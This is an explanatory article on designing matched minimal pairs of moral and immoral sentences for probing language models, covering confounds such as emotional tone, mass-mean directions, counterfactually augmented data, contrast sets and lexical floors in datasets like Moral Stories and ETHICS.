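# Matched minimal pairs for contrasting moral and immoral text

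## What is a matched moral pair, and why is matching needed?

"She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman" form a minimal pair, meaning two texts that differ as little as possible beyond the property under study. Researchers use such pairs to find out how a language model, a program that has learned to predict the next word of a text, represents right and wrong. They run both sentences through the model, record its internal activity on each, and attribute the difference in activity to morality. This attribution is sound only if the sentences differ in morality and nothing else. A matched moral pair is a minimal pair whose author has tried to keep everything the same except moral valence, which is how right or wrong people judge the described conduct to be.

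The betrayal pair comes from a dataset used in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) to track what models learn during training. Both sentences have four words and share a subject, object and tense, but their verbs differ in much more than morality. "Betrayed" is unpleasant to read and describes a grave event, while "greeted" is mildly pleasant and describes a trivial one. Betrayal also implies that the woman trusted her betrayer, whereas anyone can greet a stranger. Finally, "greeted" describes an observable act, while "betrayed" judges an act (a lie, a leaked secret, an affair) without saying what it was. Any of these differences could explain why the model's activity differs between the two sentences.

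A confound is a property that varies together with moral valence and could explain a result instead. The most obvious one is emotional tone, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant a text is. Psychologists also call this valence, but it is distinct from moral valence. A funeral is unpleasant, for example, even if nobody there has done anything wrong. Register is the level and kind of language. "He nicked a bike" and "The defendant unlawfully appropriated a bicycle" could describe the same act in two registers. The frame is the fixed wording around the part of a text that varies. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, discuss the frame "[phrase] is morally", as in "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". A part of the model that reacts to this prompt could be reacting to the topic of morality, the request to judge someone's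 conduct, or the word "morally".

### Three contrasts that look alike

The betrayal pair contrasts morally loaded text with neutral text, because greeting someone is neither good nor bad. Many such pairs together show at most whether a model can tell these two kinds of text apart. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) concedes in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* that this kind of detection is a low bar. Testing whether a model distinguishes right from wrong requires pairs that contrast moral text with immoral text, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one, an example from Liga and colleagues.

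*Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) describes a model that first sorts concepts into morally relevant and irrelevant, then sorts the relevant ones into good and bad. Its selection of irrelevant words shows how easily moral relevance can be confounded with emotional tone. The irrelevant words were those with the most neutral pleasantness ratings in a list of about 14,000, excluding any in a dictionary of moral terms. This made them emotionally flat, while the moral words presumably were not, so a classifier could have told the two groups apart by emotional strength alone.

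The last comparison is between immoral text and text that is merely unpleasant. Finding a dead rat split open behind the cupboard is unpleasant, but nobody has done anything wrong. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote scenes like this one for *Value Entanglement* to depict unpleasantness without wrongdoing, and Liga and colleagues wrote 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody's conduct is at issue. If a supposed measure of immorality gives the dead rat and a theft similar scores, it is probably measuring unpleasantness.

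Pairs of morally loaded and neutral text cannot show whether a model is responding to morality specifically or to anything emotionally striking. Reblitz-Richardson derived one direction in the model for each of six kinds of moral concern, such as care, fairness and loyalty, and found that the six directions partly overlap. Their average cosine similarity was 0.26, against 0.013 for a comparable set of non-moral concepts. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The six directions therefore share more than a general difference between neutral text and other content. The study leaves open whether the shared part is specifically moral, and describes a control for emotionally striking content as the one still missing.

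### From a text to a direction

A language model represents each token (a word or a piece of a word) as a list of numbers, which each layer updates in turn. These numbers are the model's activations. At a given layer they form a vector h, a point in a space with many dimensions (2,048 in OLMo-2 1B, the small open model that is the main one in both of Reblitz-Richardson's studies). Researchers get a single vector for a whole text by either taking the last token's vector or averaging the vectors of all tokens.

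A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from these activations. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in h, and training adjusts the weights until the sum comes out high for one class of text and low for the other. A second method needs no training at all. One averages the activations over the moral texts, averages them over the immoral texts, and subtracts:

v = mean(h_moral) − mean(h_immoral)

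The result is a direction v, a vector taken to represent the concept. Projecting a new text's activation onto v gives a score for how far along that direction the text lies. With zero set midway between the two averages, a positive score counts as moral and a negative one as immoral.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) calls this mass-mean probing and recommends it over logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe. Suppose a model represents truth and some other feature along directions that are not perpendicular, and the other feature varies independently of whether a statement is true. Logistic regression then tilts away from the truth direction to cancel the interference. The mean difference does not, because the other feature has the same average among true and false statements. This argument depends on independence, because if the other feature is correlated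 with the label, its averages also differ and the mean difference includes that gap.

With equally many texts on each side, v is also the average of the differences within pairs, so pairing the same texts doesn't change the result. Pairing matters because it changes which texts go into the subtraction. Cho and colleagues didn't use pairs. They subtracted the average of 48 sentences about bad acts from the average of 48 about good ones. In one of the good sentences the narrator smuggles clean water into a war-torn city on foot, and in one of the bad ones the narrator sets off a nuclear device in the Mariana Trench. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), differencing on paired data cancels whatever the pair shares and so isolates the behaviour of interest. The cancelling follows from algebra, but the difference isolates the behaviour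 only if the two texts share everything else.

### Why more pairs do not help

Write the difference between the two halves of pair number i as

d_i = m + b + e_i

where m is the moral difference, b is whatever else separates the moral side from the immoral side on average, and e_i is the rest, which varies at random from pair to pair and averages zero. The mean over n pairs is then

v = m + b + (1/n) Σ e_i

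If e_i has a standard deviation of σ along some axis, and the pairs are independent, the last term has a standard deviation of σ/√n. Using 25 pairs therefore reduces the random part to a fifth of σ, and using 400 reduces it to a twentieth. Adding more pairs does not reduce b.

If the good deed happens in a kitchen and the bad one in an office in some pairs, and the reverse is true in about as many others, the differences in setting cancel out in v as pairs are added. But if the bad deeds always happen in the office, "office" becomes part of the supposed direction for immorality, and adding more such pairs won't remove it. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation, where prompts that contrast a young woman with an old man yield an "age" direction that also changes the person's sex.

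The random part shrinks quickly in practice. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared directions computed from small samples of pairs with a reference direction computed from 500. For most datasets, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. This helps in choosing how many pairs to write, but it doesn't test whether the direction is right, because the small samples came from the same 500 pairs as the reference and so had the same b. A badly confounded set would converge on the wrong direction just as smoothly.

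### A toy example with two axes

Tone is a plausible candidate for b, because models do seem to have directions for it. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted vectors for 171 emotion words from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main axis along which those vectors differ runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and it correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. Results in smaller models are similar but less uniform. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) reports a search for a pleasantness axis in 14 models. In seven, the axis had a correlation above 0.85 with human judgments, and in three older small models it was too weak to detect.

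This example uses a hypothetical model with only two perpendicular axes. The first is moral, with right conduct as positive, and the second is tone, with pleasant text as positive. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

Suppose a researcher collects pairs without matching them for tone, and the good deeds read pleasantly while the bad deeds read grimly. The average difference between the two sides is (2, 3), or two units of morality and three of tone. The cosine of this direction with the moral axis is 2/√(2² + 3²) = 0.55, so it points more towards pleasantness than towards morality. A theft told cheerfully, at (−1, 1.5), scores (2 × (−1) + 3 × 1.5)/√13 = +0.69 and is wrongly classified as moral.

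A second researcher evens out the tone, though not perfectly, and gets an average difference of (2, 0.2). Its cosine with the moral axis is 0.995, and the same theft now scores −0.85. A rescue told grimly, at (1, −1.5), lies directly opposite the theft, so the first researcher's direction gets it wrong too, scoring it as immoral.

| Pairs | Average difference (moral, tone) | Cosine with moral axis | Cheerful theft | Grim rescue |
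|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched | (2, 3) | 0.55 | +0.69 | −0.69 |
| Matched | (2, 0.2) | 0.995 | −0.85 | +0.85 |

With the unmatched direction, a theft at −1 on the moral axis is classified as moral once its tone exceeds two thirds of a unit, compared with ten units for the matched direction. The second researcher's pairs still differ a little in tone, but the difference has little effect.

The unmatched direction is dangerous because it would look better than the matched one in an ordinary test. Suppose the texts on each side scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The unmatched sides lie 3.6 units apart and the matched sides only 2, so on new texts of the same kind the first researcher would report about 96% accuracy and the second about 84%. Hardly any of the first researcher's test texts would reveal the problem, because a cheerful theft lies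 three standard deviations from the average theft in that collection. Training a probe would not help either, because when the scatter is equal in every direction, logistic regression given enough data converges to the same direction as the mean difference. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a direction is moral, and a set of pairs needs tests of the matching itself.

A similar problem occurred in a real model, with topic in place of tone. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) used ten concepts from a steering benchmark. Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it writes, to push the text towards a concept. The paper compared two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single cluster of topics. On the skewed data, a direction built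 from averages had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction (in the toy example, the unmatched direction has a cosine of 0.83 with the tone axis). Its steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic component from the direction raised the score to 0.583, which is good evidence that the topic had caused the drop.

The toy example assumes that the moral and tone axes are perpendicular, but nothing guarantees this in a real model. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) includes a sketch of the case where two features overlap. Suppose the pairs are perfectly matched, so that the direction is exactly the moral axis, but the tone axis has a cosine of 0.7 with it. The cheerful theft then scores −1 + 0.7 × 1.5 = +0.05, which wrongly marks it as moral. This error comes from how the model represents the two properties, not from the texts, and a researcher would want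 to know about it. With unmatched pairs, the researcher could not tell such an overlap from a flaw in the dataset.

Morality and pleasantness can be even more closely correlated in real material than in the unmatched row of the table. Cho and colleagues tested their morality direction on sentences that run from donating a kidney to planning an attack on a crowd, and Claude Opus 4.8's ratings of the morality and pleasantness of these sentences had a correlation of 1.00. No later statistical correction can separate the two, because the set contains no text in which they diverge. Someone has to write such texts, for instance about a stallholder who sells out by noon on a fine day and keeps the extra twenty that an old man has paid by mistake.

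## What do counterfactually augmented data and contrast sets contribute?

Researchers who build text classifiers were asking people to write thousands of minimal edits several years before anyone used matched pairs to study morality inside language models. Counterfactually augmented data is training data to which people have added minimally edited copies with the opposite label, to change what a model learns. A contrast set is a group of small, label-changing edits around a test example, used to evaluate a trained model. The two methods date from 2019 and 2020, and later work has found faults in each that also apply to moral pairs.

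### Editing the training data

A classifier learns whatever predicts the label. In a collection of film reviews, "romantic" tends to appear with praise and "horror" with complaints, so a classifier gives weight to both words, although plenty of horror films are good. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) call such an association spurious if changing the feature would not change the correct label. They then paid people to edit reviews, changing only what affects the correct label.

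The editors, workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, each received a film review and had to revise it so that the opposite label applied, the text remained coherent and nothing changed unnecessarily. The researchers chose equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, read every revision and rejected about 2%, which left 2,440 reviews with one revision each.

Kaushik and colleagues repeated the exercise for natural language inference, in which a classifier must decide whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Some editors kept the premise and rewrote the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels. Others kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise, so each pair gained four revisions. *PairCFR* (2024) gives the final count as 2,266 original pairs and 9,064 revisions. The whole study involved 713 workers and cost less than $11,000.

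The sentiment results below show the percentage of test reviews that two models classified correctly. One is a linear classifier that uses only word counts, and the other is BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers commonly adapted to such tasks.

| Training reviews | Word counts, original test | Word counts, revised test | BERT, original test | BERT, revised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
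| 1,700 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The word-count classifier trained on original reviews does no better than chance on the revised ones. Adding the revisions to its training data fixes this, but its accuracy on original reviews is 1.4 points lower than if it had been trained on the same number of reviews, all original. The revisions help because editors had no reason to change the word "horror", so it appears equally often in a negative review and its positive version and doesn't help predict the sentiment. Shared content cancels in the same way when one half of a moral pair is subtracted from the other.

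The scores on revised reviews somewhat overstate the method's benefit. A word-count classifier trained and tested on revisions reaches 91.2% accuracy, compared with 80.0% for one trained and tested on originals, so the revisions must be easier to classify. This may be because editors who turned a bad review into a good one often inserted the same words, including "great", "good", "best" and "amazing". Reviews that no editor had touched are a fairer test. Kaushik and colleagues tried five kinds of classifier on Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, classifiers trained on the combined data beat those trained on an equal amount of original data. BERT's accuracy on the Amazon reviews, for example, rose from 80.0% to 85.1%.

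The clearest result for inference comes from a classifier that sees only the hypothesis. It should do no better than chance, because the label describes how the hypothesis relates to a premise the classifier never receives. Yet a small neural network trained on half a million hypotheses was right 69% of the time, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. The people who wrote the hypotheses had evidently left artifacts, unintended regularities that reveal the label. When Kaushik and colleagues retrained the network on originals and revisions together, its accuracy fell to 44%. In the combined data, the same hypothesis appears with three different premises and a different label for each, so the hypothesis alone predicts the label poorly.

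The edits account for about 16 points of that 25-point fall. The rest is due to the smaller training set, since the combined set had only 8,300 examples and the network scored 60% when trained on 8,300 unedited ones. The same design can be used for moral text. If one act appears with two motives and gets a different verdict with each, a probe cannot predict the verdict from the act alone.

Kaushik and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could tell original from revised text. On film reviews, BERT was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On inference data, none of the classifiers did much better than always choosing the more common class. Editing can therefore leave a trace that runs through a whole document. In the film reviews, the trace did not correlate with sentiment because editors had turned positive reviews negative and negative reviews positive. But if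 a researcher collected only descriptions of good deeds and had editors turn each into a bad one, every immoral text would be an edited text, and the trace would become part of the supposed direction for immorality. Starting half of the pairs from an immoral text and editing it into a moral one prevents this.

### Editing the test data

Any habits of the people who wrote a dataset appear in both its training and test examples, so a model that relies on those habits will score well. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed editing the test examples to expose such models. The principle is much older. As they note, linguists call two words a "minimal pair" if they have different meanings but differ in only one sound, such as "bat" and "pat", which shows that the language treats the two sounds as distinct.

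Their definitions start from the correct labelling of all possible inputs. Around a chosen test example x, the local decision boundary is the set of nearby inputs with their correct labels:

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

Here d measures the distance between two inputs and ε sets the limit on that distance. A contrast set is any sample from this neighbourhood, usually of inputs whose label differs from that of x. Nobody has a satisfactory d for sentences, so Gardner and colleagues relied on experts to judge which changes are small but meaningful. They preferred a dataset's creators to crowd workers because they thought the creators knew best what it should test.

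The metric for contrast sets is contrast consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every example right, including the original. It is much stricter than accuracy. A model that relies only on words the editor left unchanged gives both halves of a pair the same answer, so on pairs with opposite labels its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is zero.

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a model on each that was at or near the state of the art at the time. Scores fell on all ten, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. Five of the results are below, as percentages on each dataset's own measure.

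| Dataset | Task | Original test | Contrast set | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM | Is an argument for or against a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a paragraph | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | Count and calculate from a paragraph | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| UD English | Does a phrase belong to the verb or the noun? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

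The last row covers pairs like "We ate spaghetti with forks" and "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". A consistency of 17.3% means the parser rarely changed its analysis when the final noun changed.

The models may have scored lower because the edited examples were harder. To check, the researchers took the tests themselves on four datasets, and nobody answered examples they had written. On three of the datasets, their scores fell by 0.4 to 3.0 points, while the models' scores fell by 4.6 to 15.2. On the fourth, a reading comprehension dataset called Quoref, the researchers' scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so harder or noisier questions probably explain part of the model's drop.

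According to Gardner and colleagues, failing on a contrast set proves that a model has the boundary wrong somewhere, but succeeding proves little, because an editor can try only a few of the possible changes to any example. They also kept models out of the editing process, because an editor who watches a model's answers while writing drifts towards examples that suit that model's quirks. A researcher who revises moral pairs while watching how well a probe separates them runs the same risk.

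Contrast sets have since become a much less demanding test of plain text classification. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) presents a contrast set of 416 items in a mix of Hindi and English, in which a misogynistic slur is used as an insult, mentioned or condemned. A frontier language model labelled every item correctly, for a consistency of 100%. Lightweight classifiers labelled between 68% and 93% of items correctly, with a consistency of at most 82%.

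Small edits have exposed failures in stronger models on harder tasks. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) reported that every model tested did worse on 279 competition problems after edits that made the usual solution method fail. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) swapped words such as "max" and "min" in 50 programming problems and gave the edited problems to six leading models. In 46% of cases, the resulting program still passed the tests for the original problem. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) pairs edits that change the correct answer with edits that don't. The second kind is a useful control because a model that is merely sensitive to any change will fail on it.

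### An edit as a vector

Later results for counterfactually augmented training data were less favorable. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on either the 8,300 inference examples from Kaushik and colleagues, originals and revisions together, or 8,300 ordinary examples. They then tested the models on other kinds of text. The edited data gave no advantage, and it worsened performance on some examples with added negation. One likely reason is that minimally edited examples repeat most of the original words, so the edited set had only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary one.

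Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offered a deeper explanation, with a simple model in which an edit is a vector. A text has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two groups of features. The defining features x_r are those that make the label correct. The incidental features x_s merely happen to go with the label in the training data. Both scatter around averages that depend on the label:

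x_r = y·μ_r + noise

x_s = y·μ_s + noise

A linear classifier fitted to these data by least squares gives weight to both groups of features because both predict y, so it makes errors on new texts in which the incidental features no longer correlate with the label.

An edit adds a vector z to the features of a text and flips its label. The ideal edit is

z = (−2y·μ_r, 0)

The first part shifts the defining features from one class's average to the other's, and the zero leaves the incidental features unchanged.

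Once the edited copies are added to the data, half the texts labelled +1 are originals, whose incidental features average +μ_s. The other half are edited copies of texts labelled −1, and they keep those texts' incidental features, which average −μ_s. The average over both halves is therefore zero, and the same is true of the texts labelled −1. The incidental features no longer correlate with the label, so least squares gives them a weight of exactly zero. The method is attractive because it achieves this without anyone having to list the incidental features.

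Real editors rarely change every defining feature. x_r then splits into x_r1, which the editors change, and x_r2, which they leave alone. The averaging argument also applies to x_r2: half of the texts labelled +1 have it at +μ_r2 and half at −μ_r2, so its weight is zero. The classifier cannot distinguish a defining feature that nobody edits from an incidental one, and it learns to ignore both.

Joshi and He also conclude that incomplete edits lead to more error than no edits whenever m is below 0.767. Here m is the share of the squared length of μ_r that belongs to the edited features, so m = 1 when editors change everything that matters. This result assumes that μ_r and μ_s have length 1 and that the noise has variance 1. The error is the average squared gap between a classifier's score and an ideal classifier's score, on texts whose incidental features are unrelated to the label. Without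 any edits, it is 1/6.

That threshold is too high. The proof omits the correlation between the edited and unedited defining features, which exists because both follow the label. With the correlation included, the error after incomplete edits is

(1 − m) / (2(1 + m))

and the threshold is m = 1/2. The result survives in a milder form: in this model, edits that cover less than half of what defines the label are worse than no edits at all.

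### If every edit changes the act

Whether conduct is wrong depends on the act, the motive, whether the people affected consented, and much else. Suppose for simplicity that only act, motive and consent matter, and that they matter equally. An editor who always changes only the act (from "she returned the wallet" to "she kept the wallet") covers a third of what matters, so m = 1/3. The formula then gives an error of 0.25, which is 50% higher than with no edits. If every edit changed both act and motive, the error would be 0.10.

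The problem is just as direct for a direction computed by subtracting averages. When both halves of every pair have the same motive, the motive cancels like any other shared content, even though it is morally relevant. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call this myopia and calculate how far it turns a linear classifier away from the ideal one. If w_e is the ideal classifier's weight vector for the edited features and w_u its weight vector for the unedited defining ones, the cosine between the two classifiers is

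1 / √(1 + |w_u|² / |w_e|²)

If act, motive and consent have equal weight and the pairs differ only in the act, the cosine with the moral axis is 1/√3, or 0.58. The unmatched direction in the toy example had a cosine of 0.55. Matched pairs that all vary the same factor can therefore be as far off as badly confounded ones, though their error comes from leaving out the other factors.

This calculation assumes that a model represents act, motive and consent along separate axes. A language model may instead combine them into something like an overall verdict. Changing only the act would then shift the verdict too, so the direction from act-only pairs would also respond to motive. Researchers can test this by deriving a direction from act-only pairs and projecting motive-only pairs onto it. Liga and colleagues have a motive-only pair, "Lying to save innocent lives" and "Lying to save your public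 face". Their 73 moral pairs also vary in the size of the edit, from a single word to the whole context.

Joshi and He looked for the same narrowness in real data. They sorted the human edits to the inference examples into six types, such as inserting words, replacing words and adding or removing a negation. They then trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 revisions of one type. After training on insertions, it classified 79.3% of new insertion examples correctly, compared with 74.9% after training on the same amount of unedited data. But training on insertions gave lower accuracy than training on unedited data for four of the other five types, including replaced words (67.8% against 75.2%) and negations (55.0% against 69.3%), and higher accuracy only for deletions.

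Other results in the same paper suggest that the harm depends on the data. Training on replaced phrases, a broad category, transferred fairly well to other types of edit. On yes/no questions, training on replaced words improved accuracy on changed quantities from 61.0% to 70.8%. When edits made up only a tenth of 7,000 inference examples, most of the damage disappeared. This last remedy is of little use for a collection made entirely of moral minimal pairs, which has no ordinary text to dilute the edits.

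However, Joshi and He found that accuracy on inference sentences from other sources rose as they added more types of edit, with the total held at 1,400 examples. This suggests changing the act in some moral pairs, the motive in others and consent in others. Each type of change then contributes to the average difference, though less than if every pair used it. Using several editors may produce some of this variety without extra effort. When Kaushik and colleagues had two people edit each film review, the positions the two editors changed overlapped by only about 26%.

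Looser rewriting is another way to get variety, and *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that it made better training data for sentiment classifiers than minimal edits did. A classifier benefits from seeing many ways to express praise, but a researcher who subtracts one half of a pair from the other needs to know what changed. Minimal edits are still used for training where that sort of precision matters. For example, *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes machine-written pairs for training small language models to grade answers. The gains tend to be larger on edited pairs than on ordinary text. In *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), adding machine-written edits raised accuracy on edited pairs from 62.8% to 74.6%, but on ordinary text only from 87.2% to 88.4%.

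### Habits of human editors

Minimal editing was meant to remove artifacts, but it can strengthen them when editors favor the same kinds of change. The easiest way to make a sentence contradict another is to insert "not", and in ordinary inference data a negated hypothesis is already more likely to be a contradiction. Joshi and He found that the edits by Kaushik's workers made this association stronger. On sentences with a negation but no contradiction, RoBERTa got 63.3% right after training on unedited data and 55.7% after training on data with the edits.

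Negation is also a poor tool for moral pairs because it contrasts wrongdoing with the absence of any deed. "He did not steal the bike" is innocent only because nothing happens in it. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022), which studies sexism and hate speech, labels closer to morality, distinguishes changes to what makes a text sexist, such as its gendered terms, from general-purpose changes such as adding a negation. It cites an earlier study, *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021), as finding that some types of edit make classifiers more robust than others.

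Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, worked out how small biases in writing turn into artifacts. Imagine an author who drafts texts without any bias, but who discards a draft with probability r whenever a certain word appears with a label that feels wrong for it. Among the texts that survive, the share in which the word has the label that feels right is

1 / (2 − r)

An author who discards half of such drafts (r = 0.5) ends up with that label two thirds of the time. Writing more texts the same way makes the bias easier to detect but does not bring the share back to one half.

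They then asked when editing can remove an artifact like this. Under strong assumptions, which they admit no human editing process meets, the only practical way is for edits to any given word to flip the label about half the time. Existing contrast sets fit this prediction. In the BoolQ questions, edits to a typical word changed the answer a little less than half the time, and afterwards hardly any single word predicted the answer. Edits to the IMDb reviews changed the label every time, and individual words remained as predictive as before.

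Matched moral pairs resemble the IMDb edits because each edit is meant to change the verdict. The words that both halves share don't predict the verdict on their own, since they occur equally often on each side, but the inserted words might. If editors keep making acts wrong by adding "without asking", that phrase will predict the immoral verdict. Extra pairs with the phrase in both halves can break this link, as in "She took her own coat without asking" and "She took her flatmate's coat without asking".

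Editors also have a subtler habit of assuming context that a text leaves open. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, analyse an editor who guesses the most likely context and edits accordingly. In their example, a glowing product review probably comes from a sincere customer who likes the product, so the editor writes what a sincere but disappointed customer would have written. But the review could also come from a sarcastic customer who hates the product, and the editor never writes the different review that this customer would have written if they had liked it. Mouli and colleagues prove that a classifier trained on such edits can remain sensitive to a feature that the edits were supposed to neutralise.

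Editors of moral text often fill in the motive themselves. Given "He took his father's car keys", most would assume that he wanted the car, and would make the act innocent by having him ask first. But he might have taken the keys because his father was drunk. To remedy this, Mouli and colleagues propose giving editors several plausible contexts for each text, so that they cover the less obvious ones too.

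## How can the moral difference be kept out of single words?

In "She betrayed the woman", the verb alone shows that the act is wrong. A linear probe that separates such sentences from neutral ones may have learned little more than a list of bad words. Researchers therefore measure a lexical floor, the accuracy that a classifier reaches from word counts alone, and check whether the probe exceeds it. To lower the floor, an author can ban loaded words, or keep the same verb in both sentences of a pair and change a milder word elsewhere, so that the moral difference depends on how the words combine.

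### Banning loaded words

Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) tried a ban at large scale in *Moral Stories*. They had 130 crowd workers write short stories and kept about 12,000. Each story gives a norm, a situation and a goal, followed by two actions that achieve the goal, one that follows the norm and one that breaks it, each with a consequence. In one story, Jan wants a dog and either adopts one from the county animal shelter or buys one from a puppy mill.

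The instructions listed words to avoid when describing actions, such as "cheat", "betray" and "angrily" for immoral ones and "generous", "kindly" and "calmly" for moral ones. Writers could still use a listed word in the opposite kind of action, such as "cheating" in the action that follows the norm, or use a charged word if the story would otherwise sound unnatural. Writers also had to avoid creating one action by simply negating the other.

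To see what a classifier could still gain from wording, Emelin and colleagues trained RoBERTa to label actions as moral or immoral, and divided the stories into training and test sets in three ways:

- The norm-distance split tests the classifier on the norms least like any others.
- The lexical-bias split starts from the 100 words most typical of either moral or immoral actions. Training stories contain 2.6 of them on average, and test stories contain none.
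- The minimal-pairs split reserves for testing the stories whose two actions are most alike, measured by the number of edits that turn one into the other. These are still not minimal pairs in the strict sense. On a scale where 0 means identical, their average distance is 0.46, compared with 0.85 in the training set.

The table shows the share of test actions that RoBERTa labelled correctly.

| Input to the classifier | Norm distance | Lexical bias | Minimal pairs |
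|---|---|---|---|
| Action alone | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Action and norm | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Action, norm, situation and goal | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| All of these and the consequence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

For actions alone, removing the 100 words lowers the classifier's score by five points, and Emelin and colleagues conclude that word frequency is one of the main surface cues it exploits. But the resulting 79% is still far above chance. Part of that margin presumably comes from knowledge of the world. "Puppy mill" is not on the list of charged words, yet it identifies Jan's purchase as immoral just as clearly as "cheated" would. Part may also come from charged words too rare to make the top 100. Running a word-count classifier on the same split would have helped to separate these two explanations, but Emelin and colleagues used RoBERTa for all their classification experiments.

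High accuracy on actions alone isn't desirable, because the verdict can depend on context. In one story, James wants to eat lunch at his desk, and the moral action is to go out for a salad while the immoral one is to go out for a curry. The curry is wrong only because of the norm (respect for others at work) and the situation (an open-plan office), so the action alone gives a classifier very little information. Stories like this help explain why adding the norm raises accuracy by seven to nine points. A researcher who wanted to extract a direction from these stories could put the norm, situation and goal before each action. This text is identical in both halves of a pair, so it adds no confound, but the model's activations on "curry" would then reflect the office setting.

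RoBERTa's accuracy, 0.99 in the last row, stays at 98–99% when it receives only the action and its consequence, without the norm, situation or goal. Emelin and colleagues attribute this high accuracy to sentiment. Workers tended to give moral actions happy outcomes and immoral actions unhappy ones, so the classifier could separate them by how pleasant the consequence was. The ban on charged words covered only the actions, so consequences could still contain them. When Ashley hides her HIV status from her partner, for instance, the partner "feels betrayed".

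Emelin and colleagues say this pattern is arguably true to life for the most part, but it would still make tone a confound in a direction computed from such texts. A few stories break the pattern. In one branch of a story they print, a police interrogator treats a suspect with respect and learns nothing. In the other branch, he has the suspect waterboarded, and the suspect talks.

### Asking for similar wording

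*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a benchmark with more than 130,000 examples in five tasks. For most tasks, the researchers collected examples with different labels together and required them to have similar wording, rather than using a list of banned words. In one pair, a woman gets too much change from a clerk and either "knowingly left" or "instantly returned it". In another, Eric sees a man running towards the elevator and either holds the door with his foot or presses the button that closes it. No word in the elevator pair is morally charged, so a reader has to know what the button does to judge the action.

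For the task on everyday moral judgments, workers wrote one short scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. Five other workers then labelled each scenario, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept those on which at least four agreed. The pairs therefore contrast wrong conduct with conduct that is permissible but not necessarily good.

Hendrycks and colleagues also ran a baseline that resembles a lexical floor but is harder to beat. It represents every word by a vector of numbers learned from a large body of text, averages the vectors of all the words in a scenario, and classifies the average. Like a word-count classifier, it ignores word order. Unlike one, it has some information about meaning, because words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. On everyday moral judgments it was right 62.9% of the time, compared with 50%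 for guessing and 90.4% for RoBERTa. (About half of the scenarios in this task are long posts from a Reddit forum rather than matched pairs, so the figure for the pairs alone could be different.)

On a harder test set, the same baseline was right only 44.0% of the time. To build this set, Hendrycks and colleagues repeatedly trained two small language models on four fifths of the examples, tested them on the rest, and picked out the examples with the largest errors. A score below 50% means that single words still predicted the label, but in the wrong direction, as one would expect if the filter had picked examples whose wording misleads. Such a filter makes a test harder without making its two sides any better matched.

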